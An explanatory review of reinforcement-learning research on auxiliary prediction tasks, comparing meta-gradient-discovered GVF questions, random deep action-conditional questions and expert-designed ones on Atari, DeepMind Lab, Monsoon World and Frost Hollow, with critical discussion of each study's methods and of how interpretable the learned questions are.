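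None of the auxiliary tasks helped on every game. The researchers ranked the games by how much pixel control improved on IMPALA, to find those where such tasks were most useful. In the top ten, the agent with discovered questions did much better than IMPALA on six games, slightly better on two, and worse on two.

The paper also compares the agents' median scores on the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 games and on all 57. Veeriah and colleagues conclude that discovered questions could be as useful as handwritten ones overall, and that agents using them did much better than all the other agents in the games best suited to auxiliary tasks. The advantage over pixel control in these games especially impressed them because the ranking favored pixel control.

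The ranking favors pixel control over the discovered questions, but it may also favor the discovered questions over IMPALA. A game can rank near the top because pixel control really helped or because IMPALA happened to have three bad runs, in which case almost any other agent would seem to improve on IMPALA. If the researchers used the same IMPALA runs for the ranking and the comparison, as seems likely, the six large gains may be somewhat exaggerated. The results on all 57 games do not have this problem, and they support the more modest conclusion that the discovered questions were competitive with the handwritten ones.

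The researchers left random questions out of this experiment, so the results do not separate the benefit of discovering questions from the benefit of predicting 128 extra things.

### The same gradient by a longer route

NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews of it. The version the reviewers first read had no experiments in which the main task also trained the encoder, and the ordinary agent did better throughout than the one with discovered questions. One reviewer saw no situation where anyone would need the method. Another asked why a better encoder was useful if it did not lead to faster learning or higher scores.

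The third reviewer suspected that the discovered questions might not be adding anything. The researchers had stopped the main-task loss from training the encoder directly, as it normally does, but the same loss still trained the question network, which set the targets for the answers that trained the encoder. The method might therefore be minimizing the ordinary loss indirectly. If so, the encoder would learn nothing that it could not learn directly from the main task, and the agent should never do better than the ordinary one. The reviewer pointed out that the results matched this prediction.

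The one-step formula gives the objection some support, since its first factor is the same gradient that would normally train the encoder. The toy example supports it more strongly. The agent could have reached θ = 2 without a prediction question by minimizing ½(θ − 2)² directly, and the cumulant only carried the same information to the same weight.

The authors replied with new experiments on ten Atari games, in which the encoder also learned from the main task. The agent with discovered questions did significantly better than the comparison agents on seven games and significantly worse on one. The authors had tuned settings such as the weight of the auxiliary loss separately for each game. All three reviewers raised their scores, from 6 to 7, 4 to 6 and 5 to 6, but they asked for more runs, and two wanted a wider range of environments. A summary review from NeurIPS also called for more complete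 experiments of this kind. The 57-game experiment, with three runs per agent and a single set of settings, largely met these requests.

The reply answers the objection as the reviewer stated it. In the new experiments, the ordinary agent's encoder already received the main-task gradient directly. If the questions had only delivered that gradient a second time, they would probably not have produced large gains in so many games.

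The source of the gains is less clear. The agent may have benefited from learning about parts of the game that it would have learned slowly from reward alone, which is what the researchers intended. It may also have benefited from the look-ahead, since the meta-gradient, unlike the ordinary gradient, accounts for how a change to the encoder affects the loss over the next ten updates. In that case, the questions would have worked as a kind of improved optimizer, and it might not have mattered much that they were about the future.

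One way to separate these explanations would be to have the question network produce its targets from the current observation, giving the agent the same look-ahead but nothing to predict. Veeriah and colleagues did not run this test. Their results are good evidence that discovered questions can help an agent learn, but provide little evidence about whether the agent gained anything one would call knowledge of the game.

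### What were the questions about?

Veeriah and colleagues report no analysis of what the discovered cumulants or discounts mean. They show scores and learning curves, but no example of a discovered question, no plot of a cumulant during a game and no summary of the discounts. Some of the questions may have been about losing a life or picking up an object, or none may have matched anything familiar.

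The questions in Collect-Objects would have been fairly easy to inspect. One could draw a map of the four rooms for each question and color every square by the cumulant the agent receives there. A cumulant that was high next to the first object and near zero elsewhere would suggest a question like "How soon will I reach the first object?" The researchers had set the discounts by hand in this problem, so only the cumulants would have needed interpreting.

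The questions are much harder to interpret on Atari. Each observation consists of four gray images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a cumulant can depend on several observations in complicated ways. The discount can also change from moment to moment, and the earlier example of the robot counting steps to an obstacle showed that it can contain the most important part of a question. There are 128 pairs of cumulants and discounts, and they keep changing while the agent learns, so an interpretation that fit halfway through training might be wrong by the end.

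Simple checks could still have revealed something about the questions. For example, the learned discounts would have shown whether the agent was predicting the next few frames or the next few seconds. Each cumulant could also have been compared with changes in the score or the number of lives left. A strong match would have suggested a specific interpretation to test, and the lack of one would have ruled out the most obvious candidates.

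Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022), in *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test*, write that meta-learning approaches "do not generate human-interpretable tasks," but they cite no analysis of discovered questions to support this. A meta-gradient produces network weights without a description in words, but someone might still be able to find a description that fits. Their other complaints, that such methods need large amounts of data and are hard to tune, fit the results here better, given how much depended on the unroll length.

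Rafiee and colleagues' method avoids this problem by choosing from tasks that people can already understand. Each task is to reach a randomly selected point as quickly as possible. The program keeps the tasks whose features contribute most to the agent's value estimates for the main task and replaces the others. In a test with four rooms, tasks that the researchers wrote by hand sped up learning when the goals were in the hallways between rooms, and slowed it down at first when the goals were in the corners. Because people can read these tasks, they can guess that the hallway goals helped because an agent has to pass through hallways to reach other rooms. Veeriah and colleagues' results provide no similar basis for guessing why one set of 128 questions helped on one game and hurt on another.

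The questions in the 57-game experiment would be even harder to read than those in the first Atari experiments, where the question network processed the screen with its own encoder. To speed up learning in the larger experiment, Veeriah and colleagues gave the question network the last hidden layer of the agent's network as input. To interpret a cumulant, a reader would first have to work out what the features in that layer responded to, and those features were also changing, partly because the agent was learning to answer the questions.

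One precedent is feature control, a task Jaderberg and colleagues had tried, in which the agent learns to activate individual units in one of its own hidden layers as strongly as possible. A person can state such a task exactly, for example "make unit 37 as active as possible," without knowing what would have to happen in the game for the agent to succeed. With the discovered questions, a person would not even have a simple rule to start from, because each cumulant is the output of another small network that combines many such units.

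## Random questions that rivalled designed ones

In the 2019 experiments by Veeriah and colleagues, agents that learned from an untrained network's questions made almost no progress on Atari. Three of those researchers then joined Zeyu Zheng and Risto Vuorio to try a richer kind of random question. Their 2021 paper, *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, reports that these questions trained an encoder about as well as some of the best handwritten auxiliary tasks. Nobody chose the questions for their meaning or used meta-gradients to find useful ones, so they are a good test of whether a question has to mean something to help.

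### A graph of questions

Zheng and colleagues write their questions as a graph, a format Richard Sutton and Brian Tanner introduced in 2004 as "temporal-difference networks". A feature node stands for a number the agent can compute from its observations. A prediction node stands for a question, and its outgoing arrows, or edges, point to whatever it predicts at the next step. Some prediction nodes are also labelled with an action, and their questions assume the agent takes that action now. The paper calls the graph a "question network", but the graph has no trained weights, unlike the question network in the 2019 agent.

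The paper's example has two abstract features and six predictions. On the robot from earlier, the first feature could be the bump sensor and the second a light sensor. The robot follows its current policy except where the table names an action.

| Node | Points to | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bump sensor | What will the bump sensor read at the next step? |
| 2 | Node 1 | What will it read two steps from now? |
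| 3 | Node 1, if the robot drives forward | What will it read two steps from now if I drive forward now? |
| 4 | Node 1, if the robot turns left | What will it read two steps from now if I turn left now? |
| 5 | Light sensor, and node 5 itself | How much light will I receive from now on, counting later light for less? |
| 6 | Bump sensor and node 5 | ? |

Node 5 is an ordinary GVF. Its arrow to itself carries the discount, so each step adds the next light reading to a discounted version of the same prediction. Node 6 adds the next bump reading to the value that node 5 will have at the next step. Written out in terms of the sensors, it predicts

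$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{bump}_{t+1} + \text{light}_{t+2} + \gamma\,\text{light}_{t+3} + \gamma^2\,\text{light}_{t+4} + \dots\right]$$

Suppose γ is 0.9. If the robot is about to hit something and the light sensor will read 0.2 at every step, the correct answer is 1 + 2 = 3. The answer is also 3 (0 + 3) if the way is clear and the sensor will read 0.3 at every step. An answer of 3 could therefore mean a collision in dim light or a clear path in slightly brighter light.

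Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that what node 6 predicts is hard to describe, but point out that it is still grounded in the two features. The robot can check the prediction by waiting and adding up its sensor readings. A person can recite the formula, but it mixes two unrelated things and doesn't measure any everyday quantity. This example has only two sensors and one odd sum, and the graphs in the experiments were far more complicated.

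### The random generator

The generator starts with the features. It takes a function g with random weights, applies it to two consecutive observations and records how much the result has changed:

$$f_{t+1} = \left|\,g(O_{t+1}) - g(O_t)\,\right|$$

Pixel control, the handwritten task from UNREAL, also uses the amount of change. For Atari, Zheng and colleagues divided the screen into 16 patches of 21 by 21 pixels. The function g computed one feature per patch, a weighted sum of its pixels, with the same random weights for every patch.

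Each feature responds to some, but not all, movement in one part of the screen. For example, a patch of two pixels might have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If the first pixel brightens by 10 and the second stays the same, the feature is 5. If the first brightens by 4 and the second by 10, the feature is |2 − 2| = 0, even though more has changed on the screen.

The generator then builds the predictions in layers. The bottom layer has one ordinary GVF per feature. Each node in the layers above is conditioned on one action and points to a randomly chosen node in the layer below and a randomly chosen feature. The Atari graphs had eight of these upper layers, each with 16 nodes for every action in the game. A game with four actions therefore had 16 + 8 × 16 × 4 = 528 predictions.

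A node in the third layer might correspond to the question, "If I press left, then fire, then right, and then play as usual, what is the sum of the change in patch 7 after the first press, patch 2 after the second, and patch 7 after the third, plus the discounted changes in patch 12 from then on?" Nodes in the eighth layer assume eight actions in a row. In GVF terms, the cumulant and the target policy both change from step to step according to a random list.

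The agent can learn the answer without carrying out the whole sequence. Each node learns from the current estimate of the node below it, so it can update every time the agent takes the first action in its sequence. Its estimate stays the same when the agent does something else. An agent choosing at random among four buttons would complete a given sequence of eight presses only once in 65,536 attempts, on average.

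The generator draws the graph once, before training, and it stays fixed. Training needed no outer loop or stored copies of the weights, and Zheng and colleagues' agent ran only 6 percent slower than the same agent without the predictions.

### Telling squares apart

To see why such questions might help, Zheng and colleagues first used an empty room of 7 by 7 squares with a reward at one square in the top row. The agent moved at random and had to learn the value of each square under that policy. They trained the encoder only on prediction questions. A stop-gradient let the encoder's output pass forward to the main task but blocked the main task's learning signals from reaching the encoder. Each result is an average over ten runs.

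These first questions were all about a readable feature, which was 1 when a wall blocked the agent's move and 0 otherwise. The ordinary GVF of this feature, with a discount of 0.8, did poorly, and so did an encoder with fixed random weights. The agent is equally likely to bump into walls from each corner of the room, so the GVF has the same value in all four. Training an encoder to predict that value therefore didn't require it to distinguish the corners, although those near the reward are worth more.

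Predictions for each action did much better. If the agent predicts separately whether a wall will block a step up, down, left or right, the answers differ between corners, but still not between squares in the middle of the room, where no single step hits a wall. Zheng and colleagues found that adding layers reduced the errors, and with three layers the agent did as well as one whose encoder had learned directly from the main task.

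The number three follows from the size of the room. An agent that tries to move left three times bumps into the wall three times from the first column, twice from the second and once from the third. Moving right gives the same counts for the last three columns. Only the fourth column gives no bumps in either direction, so the predictions identify the column. The same method with up and down identifies the row.

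A full set of three-step predictions has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 questions, and each further layer has four times as many questions as the one before. The random generator avoids this growth by sampling. With the wall feature, random graphs of depth four did as well as the full set of depth four. The researchers then replaced the wall feature with random ones. A single random feature gave worse results, but performance improved as they added more, and with 64 the agent eventually matched its performance with the full set of readable questions.

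In this room, random features were a workable substitute for a feature that a person had chosen, provided there were enough of them. The number of features the agent needed is less clear, because adding features also added predictions, from 17 predictions with one feature to 1,088 with 64.

### Games and mazes

Zheng and colleagues next compared four kinds of random question on six Atari games, again with a stop-gradient. They gave each agent about the same number of predictions and ran it five times. One-step predictions for each action did worst in all six games. The full generator consistently beat a version with the same graph but no actions attached to its nodes. It also beat ordinary GVFs of random features in five of the six games, although those GVFs used many more features.

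An ordinary GVF of one of these features roughly asks "How much will this part of the screen be changing from now on?", though what counts as change is somewhat vague. The deeper questions are much harder to put into words because they involve lists of button presses and unrelated patches, but in most of the games, training on them produced a better encoder than training on the ordinary GVFs.

The largest experiment covered 49 Atari games and 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments that the agent sees in first person. The basic agent was A2C, a standard design that learns a policy and a value function together. The handwritten competitors were:

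- multi-horizon value prediction, in which the agent predicts its future reward with ten different discounts, looking between 1 and about 100 steps ahead;
- pixel control, with a grid of 400 cells;
- CURL, in which the encoder learns to recognize two randomly cropped versions of the same image as a match.

When both the main task and the auxiliary task trained the encoder, the random questions performed as well as or substantially better than value prediction and pixel control on Atari, and substantially better than both in DeepMind Lab. Zheng and colleagues also describe them as competitive with CURL. They report learning curves averaged over five runs but no table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

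The comparison seems reasonably fair to the handwritten tasks. The researchers tuned the strength of the auxiliary updates for every method on the same six Atari games, and the same setting was best for all of them. To check whether the random questions did better only because there were more of them, they also increased value prediction from ten predictions to 1,024, but this brought no significant improvement on those six games. The random generator did not depend on a lucky choice of settings either. When they tried 20 random values each for its discount, depth, number of features and number of nodes per action on *Breakout*, a range of values gave high scores.

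More surprisingly, with the stop-gradient, agents whose encoders had learned only from random questions outperformed A2C agents, whose encoders had learned from the main task, on Atari. In DeepMind Lab, they matched A2C's final performance. The stop-gradient versions of value prediction and pixel control did not outperform A2C on Atari.

An anonymous reviewer of the 2019 paper suspected that discovered questions merely passed the main task's gradient to the encoder indirectly. Random questions cannot do this, because they don't depend on reward. Reward could affect the encoder only by changing how the agent played and therefore which screens it saw. The random questions' performance is good evidence that learning to make predictions can build a useful encoder without the main task's gradient.

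However, the encoder, which consisted of three image-processing layers, was only part of the network. The policy and value function had a further layer of 512 units, trained on the main task in the normal way. That layer could select and recombine the features the encoder had learned from the random questions.

### Why random questions had failed before

This only appears to contradict the 2019 result, because the two sets of random questions were very different. The 2019 questions came from an untrained network that processed whole screens, and the cumulant was the network's output itself, not the change in it. Much of a typical Atari screen stays the same from one moment to the next, so such an output may consist largely of a constant that the agent can learn without detecting anything in the game. Using the change between consecutive outputs removes that constant.

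The 2019 questions also had no depth or actions, and there were only 128 of them. Zheng and colleagues' tests on six games suggest that depth and actions both help, although in one game the ordinary GVFs did at least as well as the deep questions.

The horizon may have been just as important. The 2019 question network computed each discount with a function that turns 0 into 0.5, and untrained networks tend to output numbers close to 0, so the random discounts may have been around 0.5. At that discount, a signal five steps away would count for only 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, of its value, compared with 81 percent at Zheng and colleagues' discount of 0.95. This is only a guess, because Veeriah and colleagues do not report the random discounts.

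The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the questions. Veeriah and colleagues list a weight of 0.0001 for the auxiliary loss, while Zheng and colleagues' joint training used the same learning rate for the auxiliary updates as for the main task's. The 2019 policy had no extra layer to make up for a mediocre encoder. Pixel control also learned almost nothing in that experiment, which suggests that the conditions were hard for any fixed task. But the discovered questions succeeded under the same conditions, so the conditions cannot be the whole explanation.

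Nobody seems to have changed these things one at a time, so the safest reading is that one simple design for random questions failed in a demanding test and a richer design succeeded in a less demanding one.

### Random and discovered questions side by side

The natural next experiment would compare rich random questions with discovered ones in the same agent, but no published test of this has turned up. Zheng and colleagues did not include a meta-gradient agent, and left for future work any methods for adapting the graph during learning. Kearney and colleagues compared discovered predictions with an expert's and with no predictions, but not with random ones.

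Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*. While testing their own method, they also compared the 2019 discovery method with random questions, using five questions per agent and ten runs. When the agents faced a new level of a video game after every episode, both did about as well as an agent with no GVFs. But the random questions came from an untrained network, as in 2019, and five questions are very few for either approach. Zheng and colleagues had found that random features worked well only in large numbers, even in an empty room.

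Rafiee and colleagues tested whether selection improves on random choice, but did not use a meta-gradient. In two grid worlds, a handful of fixed random goals clearly sped up learning compared with no auxiliary tasks. In a simulated pinball game, four random goals helped only a little. Keeping the useful goals and replacing the rest did better than fixed random goals in all three environments, over 30 runs each. Replacing goals at random did worse than keeping them fixed, so the benefit came from selection, not variety.

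Discovery could therefore plausibly improve on Zheng and colleagues' questions too. One could test this by giving two agents the same random graph, letting a meta-gradient adjust the weights of g in one and freezing those weights in the other. Any difference in their scores would show what optimizing the features had added.

### Usefulness without meaning

Zheng and colleagues' random questions also improved performance, even though the deepest ones are arbitrary sums over arbitrary button presses. Nobody would expect a node in the eighth layer to turn out to be about losing a life. So when an agent does better with discovered questions, that doesn't by itself show that it has found something important about its world that people could identify.

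The empty room suggests how such questions can help. To answer them, the encoder has to represent differences between situations, which the agent can then use in the main task. One random feature gives different answers for some squares and the same answer for others, but with 64 features, most squares are likely to get their own combination of answers. Because the help comes from the combination, a person could understand each question's formula and still not see why the score was higher.

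A gain in performance is therefore no evidence that a question has a hidden meaning. The random questions may not have been entirely meaningless, though, because people had chosen the type of question within which each one was randomly generated. They had decided that the features should measure change, that each should cover one patch of the screen, and that the questions should involve the agent's own actions. These choices suit a video game, in which things move and the player's actions have consequences.

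The results also don't show that discovered questions are meaningless. A meta-gradient could settle on an enemy's position because it is useful to predict, and the score would go up then too. In Veeriah and colleagues' experiments, training the question network made its questions far more useful than the random ones it started with, so it must have changed them in a way that mattered to the agent. It may have moved them toward objects and events that a player would recognize, or toward better-chosen versions of node 6. The scores are compatible with both, so someone would have to look at the cumulants to tell which happened.

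## Discovered questions set beside an expert's in two small worlds

Kearney and colleagues examined the questions their agents discovered. They introduced their method in a short workshop paper in 2021 and tested it further in a conference paper in 2022. Both of their test problems are tiny compared with an Atari game, so an expert can work out in advance which predictions would solve them and then check whether the agent chooses the same ones.

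### Predictions as inputs

Veeriah and colleagues' agent uses the answers to its discovered questions only to train the encoder. Kearney and colleagues' agent uses its answers as predictive features, so its controller, the part that picks actions, receives them along with the observation. The controller uses a standard method called Q-learning. It estimates how much discounted reward, written Q, will follow each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

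After each step, the controller computes a temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

Here R is the reward, and s combines the observation and the predictions. The error is positive if the action turned out better than the controller expected. The controller adjusts its weights to reduce the square of this error, and Kearney and colleagues use the same squared error to adjust the questions.

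Write η for the weights that define a question's cumulant and target policy, and v for the prediction. Kearney (2023), in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the most detailed version of the update, which amounts to

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial \eta}$$

The last factor is how much the prediction would have changed in the latest learning step if the question had been slightly different. The factor before it is how strongly the controller's estimate depends on the prediction.

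Suppose the controller's estimate was 0.4 and the outcome was worth 0.9, so the error is 0.5. The estimate rises by 2 for every 1 that the prediction rises. The prediction moves a tenth of the way to its target in each learning step, so raising the cumulant by 1 would have raised the prediction by 0.1. Multiplying the error by these two rates gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. The result is positive, which means a larger cumulant would have raised the controller's estimate and reduced its error, so the agent changes η to raise the cumulant in situations like this one.

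This calculation extends only one learning step ahead. The same shortcut failed in Veeriah and colleagues' navigation problems, where a cumulant could influence the policy only by changing the encoder. The shortcut may work here because the prediction is a direct input to the controller's estimate.

The update favors questions that reduce the controller's errors, which is not quite the same as favoring questions that lead to more reward. If a controller never receives any reward and has learned to predict none, it makes no errors, so the update doesn't change the questions.

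### A farm with hidden seasons

In the first test problem, Monsoon World, the agent tends a field and decides at each step whether to water it. The seasons follow a cycle of four steps, two of monsoon and two of drought. If the agent waters during a drought or leaves the field alone during a monsoon, the crops grow and it gets a reward of 1. Otherwise nothing grows and the reward is 0. The agent can't affect the seasons, and it sees only whether the crops have grown, not which season it is.

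If the agent waters and the crops grow, that step must have been a drought. But it could have been the first or the second drought step, so the next step is equally likely to be drought or monsoon. The agent needs information from earlier steps to do better than guess.

The expert's two questions are "How long until watering produces growth?" and "How long until not watering produces growth?" The first question's target policy is to water at every step. Its cumulant is 1 when the crops grow, and its discount is 0.9 until they grow and then 0, which ends the sum. The correct answer is 1 if the next step is in a drought, 0.9 if one monsoon step comes first, and 0.81 if two do. The second question works the same way, with a policy of never watering. Someone who knew both answers would know exactly where they were in the cycle.

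A prediction computed only from the current observation could not add any information to it. In the version in Kearney's thesis, each GVF also receives the previous step's predictions, which act as a simple memory. For example, if the last answer to the first question was 0.9, the new answer should be 1, because one step has passed.

The agent that discovered its own questions also had two GVFs. Kearney and colleagues fixed the discount and used the meta-gradient to set the target policies and cumulants. Each target policy had one probability for watering and one for not watering, which started out equal and were the same in every situation. Each cumulant was a weighted sum of the observations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

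Each agent had 30 runs of a million steps. With observations alone, the controller ended up earning about 0.5 per step, no better than tossing a coin. With discovered questions, it did about as well as a near-optimal reference agent, though one of the 30 runs failed and also earned about 0.5 per step.

The papers give conflicting descriptions of the reference agent. In 2021, Kearney and colleagues wrote that it learned the expert's two GVFs. The main text of the 2022 paper calls it an "oracle" that received the season as an input, but the appendix again describes expert GVFs. If it was an oracle, the discovered predictions were about as good as being told the season, but nobody compared their score with that of the expert's predictions. If it used the expert's GVFs, this was the intended comparison, but it could not have shown that the discovered questions were much better, because the reference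 agent was already near the maximum.

The agents differed in other ways too. The reference agent's controller looked up its estimates in a table, while the controller with discovered questions used a weighted sum of its inputs. During training, the reference agent took a random action a tenth of the time, and the agent with discovered questions did so half the time. The scores are good evidence that an agent can solve this problem using discovered questions, but we can't tell from them whether the two sets of questions would be equally useful to the same controller.

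### Different questions with similar answers

Kearney and colleagues write each policy as a pair of numbers, the probability of not watering followed by the probability of watering. The expert's policies are [0, 1], which always waters, and [1, 0], which never waters. In the successful runs, one discovered policy was close to the expert's [1, 0]. The other was near [0.8, 0.2], which means a 0.2 probability of watering on each step. The cumulants could also be quite different from the expert's, even when the value estimates were similar.

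A small calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose, for simplicity, that the discount is always 0.9 and the cumulant is 1 whenever the crops grow. Under a policy of never watering, the crops grow on every monsoon step and on no drought step. If the agent waters on one step in five, they grow with a probability of 0.8 on a monsoon step and 0.2 on a drought step. The correct answers are then:

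| Next step | Never water | Water one step in five | Always water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monsoon step | 5.52 | 5.31 | 4.48 |
| Second monsoon step | 5.03 | 5.02 | 4.97 |
| First drought step | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.52 |
| Second drought step | 4.97 | 4.98 | 5.03 |

In every column, the monsoon answers are on one side of 5 and the drought answers are on the other, so the controller could identify the season from the answer to any one of these questions. The unfamiliar policy in the middle gives the same pattern as "never water", with smaller differences.

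The choice of cumulant matters just as little. The agent observes only whether the crops have grown, so a cumulant can take only two values. As long as the two values differ, changing them can stretch, shift or flip the columns but doesn't change their pattern. Many different weights therefore describe questions whose answers contain the same information.

Watering half the time is the only policy that doesn't work, because growth is then equally likely in both seasons and the answer is always 5. The discovered policies started at exactly this point, so the meta-gradient had to move at least one of them away from it, but not to any particular place.

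Kearney and colleagues conclude that the discovered policies and cumulants make sense when compared with the expert's, and that they are "meaningful and specific to the environment". They point to the failed run, where the policy and cumulant matched neither of the types found in successful runs and the predictions did not follow the seasons. This is reasonable evidence that a prediction has to track the seasons to be useful, but weaker evidence that the agent needed these particular questions. If the calculation is roughly right, a policy picked at random and never adjusted would often have been good enough, but the experiment did not test an agent with random questions.

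### Legible form and unfamiliar content

The discovered questions are easy to put into words. If a cumulant is high when the crops grow and low when they don't, then with the policy [0.8, 0.2] the question is roughly "How much growth will I see from now on if I water at random on one step in five?" A farmer wouldn't think to ask this, but a person can state it precisely and could find the answer by trying it.

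People can read the question's form even though its content is unfamiliar. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski's condition for explainable predictions is that people can understand the cumulant, discount and policy. That condition is largely met here, but it was much harder to meet for the Atari agents, whose cumulants came from a neural network.

A person could read whatever questions the optimization produced because the researchers gave each cumulant one weight per observation and each policy two probabilities. The meta-gradient did not optimize for readability, and the same update rule would have applied with a larger network between the observations and the cumulant.

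A person can read the question correctly and still misunderstand why the agent uses it. The policy [0.8, 0.2] waters on one step in five, but in the simplified calculation, watering on one step in ten or three steps in ten would also reveal the season. The exact number may reflect where the policy started and how fast it learned, much as the cumulant's value in the earlier toy example depended on the agent's step size. A reader could instead conclude that watering on one step in five is important in Monsoon World, perhaps because the crops need a little water during the monsoon, though nothing in the rules supports this.

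### Frost Hollow

*Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second test problem, Frost Hollow. The agent moves along a row of seven squares, with a heat source in the middle and a shelter at each end. It gains half a unit of heat on each step near the source, and 6 units turn into a reward of 1. (Kearney and colleagues describe this as 12 units at one per step, which takes the same time.) After every eight calm steps, a cold wind blows for two steps, and an agent outside the shelters loses all its heat.

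A reward takes 12 steps of heating, but the calm lasts only eight, so the agent has to shelter from at least one gust to keep the heat it has collected. It can earn at most 50 in 1,000 steps. It observes its position, its heat and whether the wind is blowing now. It has to leave for the shelter before the wind starts, but it doesn't directly observe how long ago the last gust was.

The expert's question is "How soon will the wind blow?", with a cumulant of 1 while the wind is blowing and a discount of 0.9. The correct answer rises from about 1.3 just after a gust to about 2.9 just before the next one. Butcher and colleagues had one learner make this prediction and warn a second learner, the controller, when the prediction rose above 2.05. A perfect prediction passes that threshold when the wind is four steps away, and the walk from the middle square to a shelter takes three steps. Controllers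 without a warning earned nothing. According to Kearney and colleagues, many controllers with a warning earned about 30 points out of 50, and the best earned about 40.

Butcher and colleagues' controller stored its estimates in a table. Kearney and colleagues used a neural network instead and compared three versions of the agent. One received only the observations, one also received the expert's prediction, and one received a single prediction that it had chosen by meta-gradient. The discount was fixed at 0.9 and the target policy was the agent's own behavior, so the agent had only the cumulant to discover. The cumulant was a weighted sum of nine observations: seven for the agent's position, one for its heat and one for the wind.

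Over the last 1,000 steps, the agent with only observations earned an average of 7 points (standard error 2.9), the agent with the expert's prediction earned 3.3 (standard error 1.6), and the agent with the discovered question earned 18.7 (standard error 4.2). Each average is over 30 runs. Training took 249,000 steps according to the main text, but about ten times as many according to the appendix.

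Most runs must have scored near 0 or near 50, so the average of 18.7 probably doesn't describe a typical run. A standard error of 4.2 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 23, nearly the largest possible for scores between 0 and 50 with this average. The scores were spread roughly as if 11 runs had earned almost everything and 19 almost nothing. The discovered question seems to have made success more common, but still not reliable.

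One reason may be that rewards are so rare. Once the controller has learned to predict no reward, its error stays near zero until it happens to collect enough heat and avoid the wind. Before then, the meta-gradient carries very little signal, and some runs may never have got past this stage.

The comparison may also have favored the discovered question slightly. Kearney and colleagues chose each agent's settings by its score in the final 1,000 steps, the same period they used for the results. They tuned two step sizes for the agent with the discovered question, one for the agent with the expert's question, and none for the agent with only observations. Trying more settings gives more chances to find one that did well by luck, especially when runs vary this much.

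### Why did the expert's question fail?

In the abstract of the published paper, Kearney and colleagues claim performance "similar to, or better than expertly chosen" GVFs. "Better" refers to Frost Hollow, where the expert's question was easy to beat. The agent that used it scored lower than the agent with no prediction, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Kearney and colleagues conclude that a prediction's usefulness depends on how the agent learns as well as on its environment. The expert had chosen this question for a controller with a table, and its benefits did not carry over to a neural network. The threshold may also have mattered. Butcher and colleagues' controller received a simple warning, whereas Kearney and colleagues describe giving their network the prediction itself, so the network had to learn which values meant it was time to leave.

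An expert who had designed a question for this network might well have chosen a different one or presented the answer differently. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that a sensible question will help every agent, but it doesn't show that optimization generally produces better questions than people do.

### A question about heat

In successful runs, the discovered cumulant gave the most weight to the agent's own heat, not the wind. In English, the question is roughly "How much heat will I have over the next ten steps or so if I carry on like this?" Its form and content are easy to understand, although the expert chose a different question. A meta-gradient can evidently find a question that a person would recognize, at least when the agent's heat is one of the few available observations.

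Kearney and colleagues think this choice makes sense because heat leads directly to reward and an agent caught in the wind loses its heat, so a prediction of heat can contain information about both the reward and the wind. They did not test this explanation, and a detail of the design complicates it.

Butcher and colleagues' predictor received only two inputs, whether the wind was blowing and how many steps had passed since it last blew. Kearney and colleagues say their GVF used the same kind of representation. If the GVF had no other inputs, it could predict only the average future heat at a given point between gusts, regardless of the agent's current heat.

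The controller would use such a prediction mainly to track the time since the last gust. If the prediction tended to be 20 two steps after a gust and 26 six steps after, for example, the controller could infer from a value of 26 that the wind was about to return. The expert's prediction would have served the same purpose, since its correct answer rises steadily between gusts. The two questions have different meanings, but both could have given the controller the same missing information. The difference in their scores might then have come from an incidental detail, such as the size of the numbers the network received.

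Two easy tests could investigate this, and both require that the discovered question can be written down. First, a researcher could write "accumulated heat" as a fixed cumulant and give the resulting prediction to a new agent. If that agent did as well as the one that discovered the question, the advantage would not depend on adjusting the question during learning. The researcher could then rescale the expert's wind prediction to the same range and see whether the gap remained. Kearney and colleagues ran neither test.

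### Larger worlds

Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small. They did not test the method in environments that change over time or have more complex observations. In the 2021 paper, they also report that the method is sensitive to the step sizes for the question weights. They set the discounts and the number of predictions by hand, and how an agent should choose that number is still an open question. In the thesis, Kearney also leaves to future work how an agent could develop its own layers of predictions, like the touch predictions that people designed for *Minecraft*.

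More complex observations would also make the questions harder to read. Nine weights are easy to interpret when they belong to seven positions, the wind and the agent's heat. A cumulant of the same simple form on Atari would have tens of thousands of weights, one for each pixel. A person could still say how much each pixel counted, but to say what the question was about, they would have to recognize a pattern across the weights, such as the outline of an enemy or the place on the screen where the score appears.

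## Learned signals that people could read

People see a screen as objects, not pixels. Nath and colleagues, who also compared random and discovered questions, built an agent that divides the screen into objects and forms one question from each.

### One question per object

The agent finds objects using slot attention, a method that Locatello and colleagues published in 2020. Slot attention represents an image with a fixed number of slots, each of which is a list of numbers. Another part of the network redraws the image from the slots alone, and training reduces the difference between the redrawn image and the original. Different slots tend to represent different objects, so one might represent a red square and another a blue one. Reward does not affect this stage.

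A small network with weights η then turns each slot into one number, which becomes the cumulant of one GVF. A meta-gradient with an unroll length of 10 trains η on the main-task loss, much as in the 2019 question network. Redrawing the image therefore determines which object a question is about, while the meta-gradient determines what to predict about it. The researchers chose the rest by hand, using five slots, and therefore five GVFs, with the same discount of 0.99 as the main task.

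The agent uses the answers as predictive features. A learned layer converts them into a form the network can combine with its own representation of the screen, and later layers estimate the value of each action from the combination. The slots are poor early in training, which makes the cumulants erratic, so the researchers rescaled the combined features. Learning was slower and less stable without this step.

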